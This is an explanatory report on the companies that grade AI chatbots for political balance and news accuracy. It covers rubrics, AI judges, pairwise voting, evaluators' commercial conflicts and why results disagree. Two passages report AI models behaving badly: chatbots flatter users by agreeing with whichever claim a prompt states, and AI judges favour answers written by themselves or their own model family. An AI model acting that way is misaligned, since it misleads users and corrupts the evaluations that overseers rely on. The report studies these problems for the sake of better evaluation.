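# Commercial incentives and independence in startups that grade AI models' judgment, bias and balance

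## What is graded and why buyers want an outsider

AI evaluation is the testing of AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, to find out what they can do and how they behave. Some tests have correct answers, like an arithmetic exam. But a growing part of the work is subjective evaluation, which grades qualities such as political balance, tone and sound judgment that have no answer key and on which informed people can disagree. An evaluator is a person or organisation that tests AI models and reports how well they do, and a lab is a company that develops them. Startups now sell subjective grades, often to labs, so a startup may depend on income from the companies whose models it grades.

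Chatbots respond differently when asked whether voters should have to show identification, a long-running dispute in American politics. *Should there be Voter ID or not?*, an online poll by the software company Opper, collects replies from 32 models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered yes, arguing that a clear rule can strengthen confidence in elections even if impersonation at the polls is rare. It added that the cards should be free and that voters without one should have a backup, such as a sworn affidavit. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose "Not Voting". It presented the argument for voter ID based on fraud and public confidence, and the argument that strict rules shut out poor, elderly and minority voters, but endorsed neither.

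Which of the two is balanced depends on the definition. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, a report by a startup that grades chatbots on news, favours answers that engage with both sides of the voter ID debate without endorsing either, and Gemini's reply fits that description. But GPT-5.4 conceded each side's main worry before it chose, and some readers would consider that a more useful kind of balance. *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that true neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, and that developers should aim to approximate it. It can also be hard to tell whether a model took a side. In Opper's poll, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the yes-or-no choice as too crude, then favoured voter ID with free and universal access to the cards. One grader might record that as neutral and another as a yes with conditions.

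The question of which forms of voter ID Ohio accepts is easier to grade, because state law settles the answer and a grader can mark a reply right or wrong. Anthropic's *Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* (2024) describes tests in which outside experts asked Claude that question. They wrote down the "correct" answer to each factual question and the "preferred" answer to each subjective one. Unlike the correct answers, the preferred ones depend on who chose them, so a reader of the score needs to know who that was.

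Most real answers mix the two kinds of quality. One model's answer in Opper's poll gave 36 as the number of states that already require some voter ID. A grader can check that number but must use judgment to decide whether a fair answer should include it. People also disagree about where the boundary lies. In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall recalls that in early 2024 Gemini gave no verdict on whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more. Google fixed that case quickly. Hall argues that balance is a virtue only where evidence is mixed or values compete, and that it is very hard to tell those questions from settled ones.

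### The tools of grading

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions and a scoring method that an evaluator applies to every model in the same way. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a nonprofit, ran one before the 2026 midterm elections. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) covers 400 prompts to each of six companies' default models, including questions about how elections work in ten states and a few adversarial prompts about past controversies. Much of a test like this can be scored by checking the answers against election law.

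Where there is no answer key, graders need a rubric, a set of written criteria for giving or taking away credit. The rubric in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five faults, including presenting a political opinion as the model's own and "asymmetric coverage", which means stressing one view when several are legitimate and the user did not ask for a single side. OpenAI notes that this kind of bias can appear even when every fact is right.

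An AI judge is a language model that grades other models' answers. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5. It read pairs of answers that one model gave to opposite requests, such as a case for Democratic health policy and a case for the Republican one. The technical companion, Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, lists the judge's three options: the first answer is better, the second is better, or the two are similarly helpful. A pair counts as even-handed if the judge assigns a probability above 50% to "similarly helpful", and a model's score is the percentage of its pairs that pass.

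People can instead compare answers in a pairwise vote, choosing the better of two without knowing which model wrote which. On the website of Arena, formerly LMArena, a visitor types a question, reads two unnamed answers and picks one. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports a similarly blind survey that asked about slant rather than quality. The survey gathered 180,126 judgments from 10,007 Americans on 24 models and 30 political topics.

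A held-out test is a set of questions that the evaluator keeps secret from the labs so that nobody can train a model on them. For example, an evaluator might write two hundred questions about voter ID and release only the scores. Anthropic's 1,350 pairs of prompts are not held out, since anyone can download them.

### Who grades, and what they stand to gain

Labs routinely grade their own models, and much of this is quality control. They also publish results, and good ones help them sell a model and answer politicians who accuse it of bias. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. Anthropic graded its rivals' models as well as its own for even-handedness. Its two Claude models scored 95% and 94%, above GPT-5 at 89% and Meta's Llama 4 at 66%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Musk's Grok 4 scored slightly higher, at 97% and 96%, which is some evidence that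 Anthropic didn't crudely favour its own models.

Companies grade models for money. LMArena offers evaluations to enterprises, developers and the labs themselves, Forum AI charges a monthly fee, and the British standards body BSI sells technical tests of language models to organisations that use them. These evaluators have conflicting incentives, because an alarming result advertises the need for their services, but a harsh grade for a particular lab may lose them a contract.

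Nonprofits depend on donors and attention, and some promote a cause. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group, asked six chatbots whether the United States should adopt a digital ID and whether digital IDs threaten free speech. Only ChatGPT gave a definite no to the first question. All six answered the second with arguments for and against, and the group faulted them for this because none conceded that the risk to free speech remains whatever the benefits. Such answers would pass as balanced under Forum AI's rule. Less openly partisan research institutes also test chatbots for political lean, as Brookings did with seven in *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* Nonprofits can also have working ties with labs. An ISD director was among Anthropic's partners in its 2024 election testing, two years before ISD graded Claude alongside its competitors.

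News organisations want readers, and they also have commercial dealings with labs. The Washington Post published its test, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), with a disclosure that the newspaper has a content partnership with OpenAI. The EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, acknowledges in its research with the BBC that broadcasters studying how AI assistants handle news have a stake in how those assistants represent their work.

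Academics benefit when they publish and when others adopt their methods, and the best-placed often have industry ties. Hall, a co-author of the large survey on slant, discloses paid advisory work for Meta on unrelated matters. He also advises Forum AI, according to the note under its *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*. Ruth Appel helped write both the paper on the impossibility of neutrality and Anthropic's neutrality test.

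Governments are involved mainly as buyers that set conditions. The US government, for example, requires the models that federal agencies buy to be ideologically neutral. Because officials also care how chatbots describe them, Hall wants evaluators to be independent of the state as well as of the labs.

### Why buyers want an outsider

Campbell Brown, who used to be a television anchor and Meta's head of news partnerships, runs Forum AI. She complains in The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, a Bloomberg story, that the labs "are essentially grading their own homework". Freedman and Hadfield (2026) use the same metaphor in the title of a commentary, *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*.

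The argument behind the slogan does not depend on anyone being dishonest. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* points out that a lab which tests itself decides how to test, which failures matter, what score is good enough and which results to disclose. Staff under ordinary pressure will tend to make those choices in ways the company finds acceptable. Hall also worries that when a lab uses its own model as the judge, the judge may share any slant the model acquired in training. In his research, language models' grades for political slant often differed from what Americans perceived.

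Buyers also have practical reasons to want an outside grader. A bank or hospital that offers the public a chatbot will be held responsible for what the chatbot says, and few such buyers can test it properly themselves. Brown expects business customers to treat accuracy as a minimum requirement. Labs want a grade that others will believe. BSI advertises that its service "builds credibility through trusted third-party AI verification", and the organisation whose system is being tested is the customer.

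An outsider in that position has staff to pay and wants the lab to renew its contract. Forum AI says that when labs evaluate themselves, pressure affects well-meaning people without their noticing. This applies equally to a firm that depends on labs for revenue, and Forum AI counts labs among its intended customers.

### Independence and accuracy

An evaluator can be independent without being accurate, or the reverse. It is independent if it has no stake in the result. It is accurate if the result is right or, for a quality without an answer key, if the grade tracks the quality the evaluator claims to measure.

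The survey respondents who compared unnamed answers had about as little commercial stake in the outcome as any grader could, but they could still be wrong. Hall conceded to Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, that users may find a factually incorrect statement neutral and a correct one slanted. Anthropic, by contrast, had an obvious interest in the result of its own test, but it published its prompts and grading instructions. When it ran GPT-5 as a second judge, the two judges agreed on even-handedness in 92% of cases. The scores may well be sound on the definition Anthropic chose.

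The Washington Post's test is harder to classify. Despite the partnership, the paper ranked OpenAI's model as the most skewed of those it tested, finding that 80% of its answers gave only left-leaning arguments. A finding against the grader's own interest is a stronger sign of honesty, but it does not establish accuracy. The Post limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side, and Anthropic objected that people do not use Claude that way. OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the results or the one-sided answers. The scoring also rewarded Gemini for giving both sides on whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, though no other model argued for conquest.

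### Why a bent grade is hard to detect

Anyone with a calendar could expose an evaluator that marked a wrong election date as right. Evaluations of Grok's political slant disagree, and no fact would show one of them to be wrong. The American survey respondents placed the models of Musk's company second for left-leaning slant in spring 2025, and placed Grok first in a later round that summer. That November, Anthropic scored Grok 96% for even-handedness. In 2026, Forum AI found that its failures leaned right four times as often as left. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* gives the Post's figures for Grok as 40% left-leaning only, 33% right-leaning only and 27% both. Some of the variation may be real, because the versions differ. In *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, The Decoder notes that Grok's answer on trans rights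 matched Musk's public position and suspects deliberate steering. But the evaluators also asked different questions and counted different things.

That latitude lets an evaluator with a stake in the result tilt a grade through the choice of questions, the wording of the rubric, the judge, the pass mark or the way it runs each model, and still give a respectable defence of each choice. Anthropic ran Claude with its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), which included guidance on even-handedness, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic disclosed this, explained that it used system prompts where they were public, and warned that they can change the scores appreciably. Gemini still came top, but a reader who saw only the ranking could not tell whether such a choice was necessary or just suited the evaluator.

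The choice of denominator can matter even more. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. That estimate covers all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with politics, while the Post's 80% covers only answers to contested political questions, and from a newer model. Both numbers can be true, and a company's marketing department will prefer the more flattering one.

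Spot checks are of limited use for catching a biased evaluator. Human graders in a comparison similar to Anthropic's agreed only 85% of the time, and Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* describes experts who apply the same criteria in good faith and reach different conclusions. Someone who rechecks a few dozen verdicts should therefore expect to dispute several, whether or not the evaluator is honest. Random disagreement averages out over a thousand questions, but a small, consistent lean still shifts the final score.

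Publishing everything, as Anthropic did, lets others rerun a test with a different judge or rubric and see whether the ranking holds. It also lets every lab see the questions in advance. Keeping the questions private avoids that problem, but outsiders must then trust the evaluator about the questions as well as the grades.

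## How opinions become a score

Forum AI, Arena and Anthropic turn opinions about chatbots' answers into scores in different ways. Forum AI has experts set criteria and builds AI judges to apply them. Arena collects votes from the public. Anthropic asks a model to help opposite political sides with the same task and has an AI judge compare the two answers. In each case, the evaluator makes choices that affect the score.

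### Forum AI's experts and criteria

Forum AI starts by collecting political questions from online sources, aiming to cover what people ask chatbots. The mix of questions affects the score because a model may handle taxes well and abortion badly. OpenAI also had to choose a mix for its bias test, which combines typical prompts with deliberately charged ones. Suppose a model shows bias on 2% of typical prompts and 30% of charged ones. Its overall bias rate would be 4.8% if one prompt in ten were charged and 16% if half were.

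The company then picks its experts. Those for geopolitics include the historian Niall Ferguson, the journalist Fareed Zakaria, former Secretary of State Tony Blinken and former House Speaker Kevin McCarthy, according to AIChief's *Campbell Brown, ex-Meta news chief, on governing AI's truth*. Forum AI looks for people from different professions who can state opposing arguments fairly, and does not insist on equal numbers from each party. It expects the experts' public reputations to make them hard to pressure. Reputation probably does deter crude favours to a customer, though experts may still have financial ties to the company. But Forum AI alone decides who counts as dispassionate. A bipartisan panel of eminent former officials and commentators can also share assumptions, for instance about America's role abroad, that many voters in both parties reject.

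In long interviews, the experts explain how they would analyze an answer to a hard political question, and Forum AI's staff turn their explanations into written criteria. This takes a good deal of interpretation. An expert might say that a fair answer on voter ID "takes fraud seriously". Someone then has to decide whether one sentence conceding that fraud happens is enough, or the answer must also discuss how often it happens.

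The experts next apply the draft criteria to answers from real models. Forum AI looks for places where they disagree, rewrites the criteria and tries again, checking inter-rater reliability, the degree to which graders working separately reach the same verdict. Agreement can rise just because the criteria have become shallower. If experts keep disagreeing over whether an answer "gives the strongest version of each argument", an evaluator could replace that with "mentions an argument from each side", and the experts would then agree more often. Forum AI stops revising when the criteria produce verdicts that its experts recognise as their own. This offers some protection against shallow criteria, but it also makes the panel's instincts the final standard.

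The company brings in AI judges only then, and calibrates them on the experts' grades and reasoning. It wants the judges to reproduce the "central tendency" of expert opinion. If three experts fail an answer and two pass it, a judge that fails it agrees completely with the consensus but with only 60% of the experts, and the published score doesn't show this split.

The judges then grade thousands of answers. Forum AI refers the hardest cases to a bipartisan panel and its own leadership team. Human review of close cases is sensible, but the leadership also runs a business that intends to sell to labs, and a grader can most easily lean one way unnoticed when a case is close.

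### NewsBench

Forum AI published its NewsBench results in May 2026. It gave 3,136 prompts to four chatbots and graded 12,542 responses for factual accuracy, neutrality and source quality. Forum AI revised its judges until they agreed with the expert consensus 86% of the time. AIChief reports that the company's goal is about 90% agreement. The 86% figure is more informative if Forum AI measured it on answers it had not used to tune the judges, because repeated tuning on one set of answers raises agreement on that set more than on new ones.

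About 30% of responses contained at least one factual error. ChatGPT did best, with errors in about 9% of its responses, followed by Gemini at 25%, Claude at 41% and Grok at 43%. Many of the mistakes were small, such as a share price off by a few dollars or a market date off by a day. Claude had the highest average score for source quality despite its high error rate.

Marking a whole response as wrong for one error penalises long answers. If each factual claim has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with ten claims has an 18% chance of containing an error, and an answer with twenty has a 33% chance. A chatbot that gives longer answers can therefore score worse even if each claim is just as likely to be right. Forum AI could have counted errors per claim or weighted them by seriousness, which might have changed the gaps between models.

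Other tests of news accuracy have produced very different numbers. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test of six models on 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from same-day BBC reporting, each with one fact to get right. Grok 4 answered 95% correctly, and the four leading models were within eight percentage points of each other. Accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points when models could answer freely. When some questions included a false detail, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 19% and Grok 4's to 70%. Factual accuracy can be checked against an answer key and still varied this much with the format of the questions, so grades for neutrality are likely to be at least as sensitive to it.

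Almost a quarter of the responses in NewsBench failed on neutrality. ChatGPT's failures leaned left 16 times as often as right, Claude's 13 times and Gemini's 5 times. Grok's leaned right 4 times as often as left. On election prompts, all of Claude's directional failures leaned left, as did 92% of ChatGPT's and 90% of Gemini's, while 76% of Grok's leaned right. These figures give the direction of each chatbot's failures, not how often it failed.

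Forum AI's headline was that a chatbot's answer to a question about the midterms has a 90% chance of being materially flawed. The company counted a response as flawed if it contained a factual error, leaned clearly to one side or cited a foreign state-controlled outlet. It found factual errors in about one in three responses on topics relevant to voting. If the rate was similar for questions about the midterms, more than half of all the responses must have been counted as flawed only for their slant or sources. A grader who accepted an occasional link to a state-controlled outlet such as China Daily would get a lower number from the same data.

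### What judge errors do to a score

A judge that agrees with the experts 86% of the time disagrees with them 14% of the time. Treat the experts as correct and assume the judge errs equally often in both directions, failing 14% of good answers and passing 14% of bad ones. If p is the true share of bad answers and e is the error rate, then

measured failure rate = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

If a model truly fails on 10% of answers, the judge correctly flags 8.6% of all answers as failures and wrongly flags another 12.6%, for a measured failure rate of 21.2%. For a model that truly fails 25% of the time, the measured rate is 32%. The judge's errors more than double the first model's failure rate and shrink the gap between the two models from 15 points to 10.8. Testing more answers does not correct this, because the judge keeps making the same kinds of mistakes. Larger samples reduce only the variation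 due to chance, which is already small. With about 3,100 answers per chatbot, chance moves a measured rate of 25% by only about 1.5 points either way.

If judges wrongly passed bad answers at the same rate as they wrongly failed good ones, the gaps between models' scores would shrink but the models' order would not change. NewsBench's results suggest that the two rates differed. A judge that wrongly failed 14% of good answers would give every model a failure rate of at least 14%, yet ChatGPT's measured rate of factual error was 9%. On accuracy, the judges must have been more reliable than that, or at least less likely to fail good answers, and they may have been less reliable on neutrality.

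Errors that differ between models are more damaging. For example, two chatbots might each truly fail 10% of the time. The judge might miss 14% of the bad answers from both, but wrongly fail 10% of the first chatbot's good answers and 18% of the second's, perhaps because it penalizes the second one's blunt style. The measured failure rates would then be 17.6% and 24.8%, a gap of seven points between two equally good models. If the test contained equal numbers of answers from each, the judge would still agree with the experts 86% of the time. To detect this, an evaluator has to report agreement separately for each model and each kind of error.

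An agreement figure also needs a baseline. If a quarter of answers fail on neutrality, a judge that passed every answer without reading it would agree with the experts 75% of the time. Cohen's kappa is a standard statistic that adjusts for chance agreement. Two graders who each failed a quarter of answers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Against that baseline, 86% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Many researchers would accept that kappa for a difficult judgment, but it indicates weaker agreement than the 86% figure suggests.

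### Arena's pairwise votes

Arena needs neither experts nor criteria. It turns millions of its visitors' blind votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a positive number s for its strength and assumes that

probability that A beats B = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 75 of 100 against C. If C has a strength of 1, B's is 3, because 3/(3 + 1) is 75%, and A's is 4.5, because 4.5/(4.5 + 3) is 60%. The model predicts that A would beat C 82% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. Arena publishes ratings on a scale like the one used in chess, where a rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength, plus a constant. If C's rating is 1,000, B's is about 1,191 and A's about 1,261.

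Real votes are rarely this consistent. If A and C were compared directly and A won only 70 of 100 votes, no set of strengths would match all three results. The software then looks for the strengths that make all the votes together most probable, so a surprising result between A and C also changes B's rating. A model's rating therefore depends partly on which opponents it faced.

Arena makes fewer judgments about individual answers than Forum AI does, but it still has considerable discretion. It decides which models appear, how often they are compared with each other, which votes to discard as spam or manipulation, and how to count ties. It can also add terms to the calculation to adjust for length and formatting, on the theory that people reward long answers with many headings whatever their content. This adjustment can change the order of the leaderboard. Arena also decides whether a lab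 may test several versions of a model and publish only the best result.

The larger difficulty for subjective qualities is that a vote records a preference but not the reason for it. Suppose one model argues against voter ID laws and another presents both sides. If 60% of the people voting on the answers oppose such laws, and everyone prefers the answer closer to their own view, the one-sided model wins 60% of the votes and earns a rating 70 points higher. The Bradley-Terry ratings would correctly summarise those people's preferences, but would put the models in the wrong order as a measure of balance. The large survey of Americans by Hall and his co-authors avoided part of this problem by asking people directly about slant, though partisans still had to recognise slant in answers they agreed with.

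Pairwise choice seems to suit people better than scoring, at least in some professional work. JudgmentBench, a 2026 dataset by Russell Yang, Ruishi Chen and colleagues, compares the two methods on 30 legal tasks, using 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices from practising lawyers. PulseAugur's *JudgmentBench dataset shows preference judgments outperform rubrics for AI evaluation* reports how well each method ranked the answers in order of quality, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Pairwise choices had a correlation of 0.908, compared with 0.150 for rubrics, and took the lawyers less time.

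This result is awkward for any company that sells expert rubrics, because the graders in both arms were experts. One plausible explanation is that lawyers can quickly tell which of two memos is better but have trouble expressing the difference as points on separate criteria. The result may not apply to Forum AI, because lawyers share professional standards that partisans lack, and because Forum AI revises its criteria with its experts over several rounds, which may fix some of the problems with a rubric written once. Pairwise choices also can't fully replace rubrics, because they only rank answers, and the best of four answers about polling hours may still be wrong.

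### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's method combines parts of both approaches by having a judge compare two answers according to written instructions. A model fails if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

Anthropic chose 150 topics, nearly all from current American politics, and nine types of task, including essays, stories, jokes and requests to evaluate evidence. It gave every pair the same weight, so a minor controversy counted as much as abortion. It tested one reply at a time, so it didn't measure drift over a long conversation. The company acknowledges that it had to choose how strict to be. If it required words like "although" to appear at the same point in both answers, models would rarely pass. If it compared only length, it would miss an essay that was equally long but much less persuasive. Anthropic settled on what it called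 "a happy medium", but a stricter or looser evaluator could have justified a different pass rate.

Anthropic used three measures and made even-handedness the main one, on which its models scored in the mid-90s. Scores were far lower for how often a model acknowledged opposing views within a single answer. Claude Opus 4.1 did so 46% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 35%, Grok 4 34% and Llama 4 31%. Anthropic originally published 28% for Sonnet 4.5 and corrected it eleven days later, which moved Sonnet 4.5 from below Grok 4 and Llama 4 to above both. Someone who thinks a fair chatbot should always mention the other side would consider 46% a poor result, but someone who asked for a persuasive essay might find the caveats annoying. The third measure was refusals, which ranged from almost none for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4.

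Anthropic has since reported higher scores. Its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), published in April, reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In October, three newer models scored 99%, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, a site that machines write and run, checked five Anthropic pages and did not find the number of pairs, the judge's name or a margin of error for the October result. Without those details, readers cannot tell how much of the rise came from better models and how much from changes in the test. Anthropic also trains Claude to behave in roughly the way the test rewards. That is a legitimate way to improve a product, but it makes a near-perfect score less informative about any other kind of balance.

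The site also ran 36 of its own mirrored pairs through two of the new Claude models, using other companies' models as judges. Alibaba's Qwen passed Sonnet 5.5 on all 36 pairs and Haiku 5.5 on 34, and Google's Gemini passed each model on 35. These results mildly support Anthropic's claim, but with so few pairs, 34 out of 36 is compatible with a true pass rate as low as 82%.

### Judges that favour their own family

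Those outside judges matter because AI judges may favour models like themselves. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared AI judges' choices with people's in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human graders did, and an early Claude model favoured itself by about 25%. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the researchers considered their data too limited to establish a general bias. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found stronger evidence in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. GPT-4 and Llama 2 could tell their own summaries from those written by people and other models more often than chance. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own text better, the models' preference for it also grew.

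A model that prefers its own answers is not necessarily biased, since its answers may be better. The early findings are worrying because of the comparison with human graders. Hiding the models' names does not solve the problem if the judge can recognise a familiar style.

When Anthropic checked its Claude judge against GPT-5, the two judges' even-handedness scores for six models had a correlation of 0.86. This is limited evidence that the judges agree, because one very low scorer, such as Llama 4, can produce a high correlation even if the judges order the other five differently.

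The largest disagreement concerned Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer only said that the issue was complex and that people disagreed, instead of doing what the user asked. It also passed some pairs in which one side received clearly better arguments. Claude failed both kinds. Anthropic says Claude was applying a stricter standard of equal treatment, and the examples make this believable. But Anthropic also trains its models to meet that standard, so a Claude judge could favour Claude's answers even without recognising them as its own. Using a judge from another company reduces this risk, although labs train their models in similar ways and the models may share some blind spots.

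### Why evaluations of political balance disagree

In a test published in June 2026, The Washington Post put 30 questions to each of six models and sorted the answers by whether they contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones or both. The table shows the Post's results for the four best-known chatbots alongside those of Anthropic and Forum AI. The Post's figures are as reported in Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026).

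| Company | Anthropic, November 2025: pairs treated even-handedly | Washington Post, June 2026: left only / both / right only | Forum AI, May 2026: direction of neutrality failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 80 / 17 / 3% (GPT-5.5) | 16 to 1 left |
| Anthropic | 94–95% (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1) | 43 / 57 / 0% (Opus 4.8) | 13 to 1 left |
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7 / 93 / 0% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 5 to 1 left |
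| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 40 / 27 / 33% (Grok 4.3) | 4 to 1 right |

The evaluations partly agree on how the models compare. Google's model came out best or close to it on each measure. OpenAI's did worst of the four in Anthropic's and the Post's tests and had the most lopsided failures in Forum AI's. This agreement deserves some weight because the evaluators used different questions and graders. But the results differ on the size of the problem. Anthropic's column would lead a reader to conclude that political bias is nearly solved, and the Post's that it is rampant.

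Prompts explain much of the Post's high figure for OpenAI. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the experiment while removing its conditions one at a time. With the Post's instructions, GPT-5.5 gave left-only answers about 80% of the time. The share fell to 62% without the 30-word limit and to 34% without any of the Post's instructions. The replication then dropped questions that did not divide the parties, such as the one about military conquest, and kept only those on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans the right-leaning one. On these, 15.8% of GPT-5.5's answers were left-only and 81.1% gave both sides. Claude Opus 4.8's left-only share fell from 38% to zero.

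The Post told models not to give "the essay" a title, and the replication suggests that the word "essay" may have prompted them to argue for one side, though the differences were within the margin of error. Real users rarely impose such conditions, and they seldom ask chatbots to choose for them. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, in an analysis of 250,000 conversations, about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, policy or social issues, and only about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. A short forced answer may still reveal a tendency that caveats would obscure in a longer one, but the Post's test is a poor guide to what most people see.

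Definitions matter about as much. When the LessWrong replication rescored its outputs for any net preference instead of for missing arguments, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers leaned left to some degree. On two other measures, only 21.1% failed to give right-leaning arguments real consideration, and 10.5% took a solidly left position overall. A critic and a defender of OpenAI could each cite an accurate number from these results. Claude did better on the same measures, with 29.5% of its answers showing a leftward preference and none taking a solidly left position.

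How Grok and Gemini compare in the Post's figures also depends on the definition of balance. If balance means giving left-only and right-only answers equally often, the two are equally balanced, because each gave left-only answers seven percentage points more often. If balance means presenting both sides of a question, Gemini did so in 93% of answers and Grok in 27%. Brookings used another definition when it gave chatbots political quizzes designed to place people on a partisan scale. A chatbot that always chose the moderate option would look neutral on such a quiz without ever presenting anyone else's view.

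Anthropic and Forum AI can even give opposite grades to the same habit. NewsBench included one prompt stating that voter ID laws protect democracy and another stating that they threaten it. ChatGPT failed both because it agreed with whichever claim it was given. Many prompts in Anthropic's test instruct the model to argue for a position, and a model passes if it argues equally well for whichever side the user names. Both rules are reasonable, since Forum AI is looking for chatbots that flatter their users and Anthropic is looking for chatbots that help one side more than the other.

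Where the categories were simple, the choice of grader seems to have mattered least. In the replication, GPT-5.6 Sol matched the Post's labels on 178 of 180 answers. Graders disagreed more when they had to judge how much weight an answer gave each side. Claude Fable 5 agreed with 85% of GPT-5.6 Sol's initial verdicts, and most of the disagreements were over answers that mentioned right-leaning ideas but gave them little credence, which Fable 5 tended to count as presenting both sides. Sustainability raters disagree about companies for similar reasons, since they differ in both what they measure and how they measure it.

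The models also changed between the tests, so nobody can tell exactly how much each difference contributed to the gap between Anthropic's 89% for GPT-5 and the Post's 80% for GPT-5.5. The replication could separate the effects of wording, question choice and definition within the Post's test because the newspaper had disclosed its instructions and labels. Doing the same for NewsBench would require having another evaluator's judge score answers to Forum AI's prompts, and having Forum AI's judges score answers to another evaluator's prompts.

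## What evaluation firms sell and who pays

Anyone can read Arena's leaderboard or Forum AI's NewsBench results for free. Rankings like these bring an evaluator attention but little money, since one reader can pass the results on to everyone else. Evaluation firms therefore earn most of their money from other products. Many of their buyers are rated parties, the companies whose models they grade. An arrangement in which a company pays for its own grade is called rated-party-pays.

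### The products

Labs buy private reports on how their models perform, usually shortly before a release, while they can still fix what the evaluator finds. This gives them good reason to want to hear about problems. Businesses buy private reports when they are choosing a model or about to launch a customer chatbot. Many could do the work themselves. Zhang (2025), in *LMArena*, cites a finding by Scale AI that 72% of enterprises developing AI systems run their own evaluations. An outside firm therefore has to offer something a buyer's staff can't, such as famous specialists or millions of users.

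A public ranking mostly advertises the evaluator. Sacra's *Design Arena* describes a voting site with about ten employees that sells evaluation contracts, custom benchmarks and licences to its data on people's preferences. These products have the site's highest margins because it can resell the same votes without providing much more free use of AI models. Labs that rank well also get publicity.

A certificate declares that a product or company meets a standard. The company seeking the certificate pays for it, often because a customer has asked for proof. ISO 42001, for example, is a voluntary standard for AI systems. Fortune (2025) reports that Navrina Singh, whose company Credo AI helps businesses comply with AI rules, complained that the standard deals too much with high-level policies and too little with testing. A certificate for a subjective quality would have another weakness, because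 it turns a score into a pass or a fail. If the pass mark for political balance were 90% on a test of 200 questions, a lab at 89% would need to pass only two more questions and would have a strong reason to dispute the borderline answers.

Some evaluators sell access to their AI judges. The customer's software sends an answer to the judge over the internet and receives a grade. Labs and businesses can repeat the grading every time they change a model, without waiting for a panel of experts. Labs can also use the grades to train models.

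The market for training data is much larger, and labs buy this data while building or improving a model. It may consist of questions with expert-written answers, or of people's choices between pairs of answers. The lab hopes its model will learn to answer as the experts would.

Expert commentary helps chatbots answer questions about events too recent for their training. After a coup or a market crash, specialists write an analysis that a chatbot can look up when someone asks about the event. The company running the chatbot pays for access and hopes this will keep the chatbot from giving a confident wrong answer while the facts are still coming in.

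An evaluator can sell any of these by subscription. A monthly fee gives it a steadier income than single reports and gives the customer new results as models change, but it also gives the customer regular chances to cancel.

### Forum AI

Forum AI sells most of these products. Brown founded it with Robbie Goldfarb, who had worked on AI trust and safety at Meta. According to Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI*, the company had a network of more than 500 experts at launch and charged a monthly fee to evaluate how AI systems handle difficult topics. A lab subscribes to learn whether its chatbot strikes the right tone on a war or a mental health crisis, and which perspectives it leaves out. Forum AI also works with institutions such as the Cleveland Clinic, the Carnegie Endowment and the Manhattan Institute to check its audits and recommendations.

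Forum AI's *When AI Needs Judgment, Not Just Data* lists benchmarks, human evaluations, AI judges and "targeted training data" among the company's products. *Forum AI Scales Elite Experts for LLM Evaluation*, a machine-written summary of the company's website, adds certifications, reports with recommendations, collections of news material for chatbots to consult, and ready-made sets of questions and answers for training. The certifications are less certain than the products Forum AI describes in its own posts, because machine summaries can be wrong.

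Forum AI sells both evaluations and the data to fix the weaknesses they find. When it finds gaps across several AI systems, "our experts fill them with original content", and when major news breaks they supply analysis, often within minutes. Selling both partly offsets the pressure to please labs, because a critical report creates demand for data. But it also gives Forum AI a reason to find gaps that its experts can fill. Once a lab has trained a model on Forum AI's data, the next evaluation partly grades Forum AI's own work. A judge that reflects the same experts' views would probably score the new answers highly, even if no one else saw an improvement.

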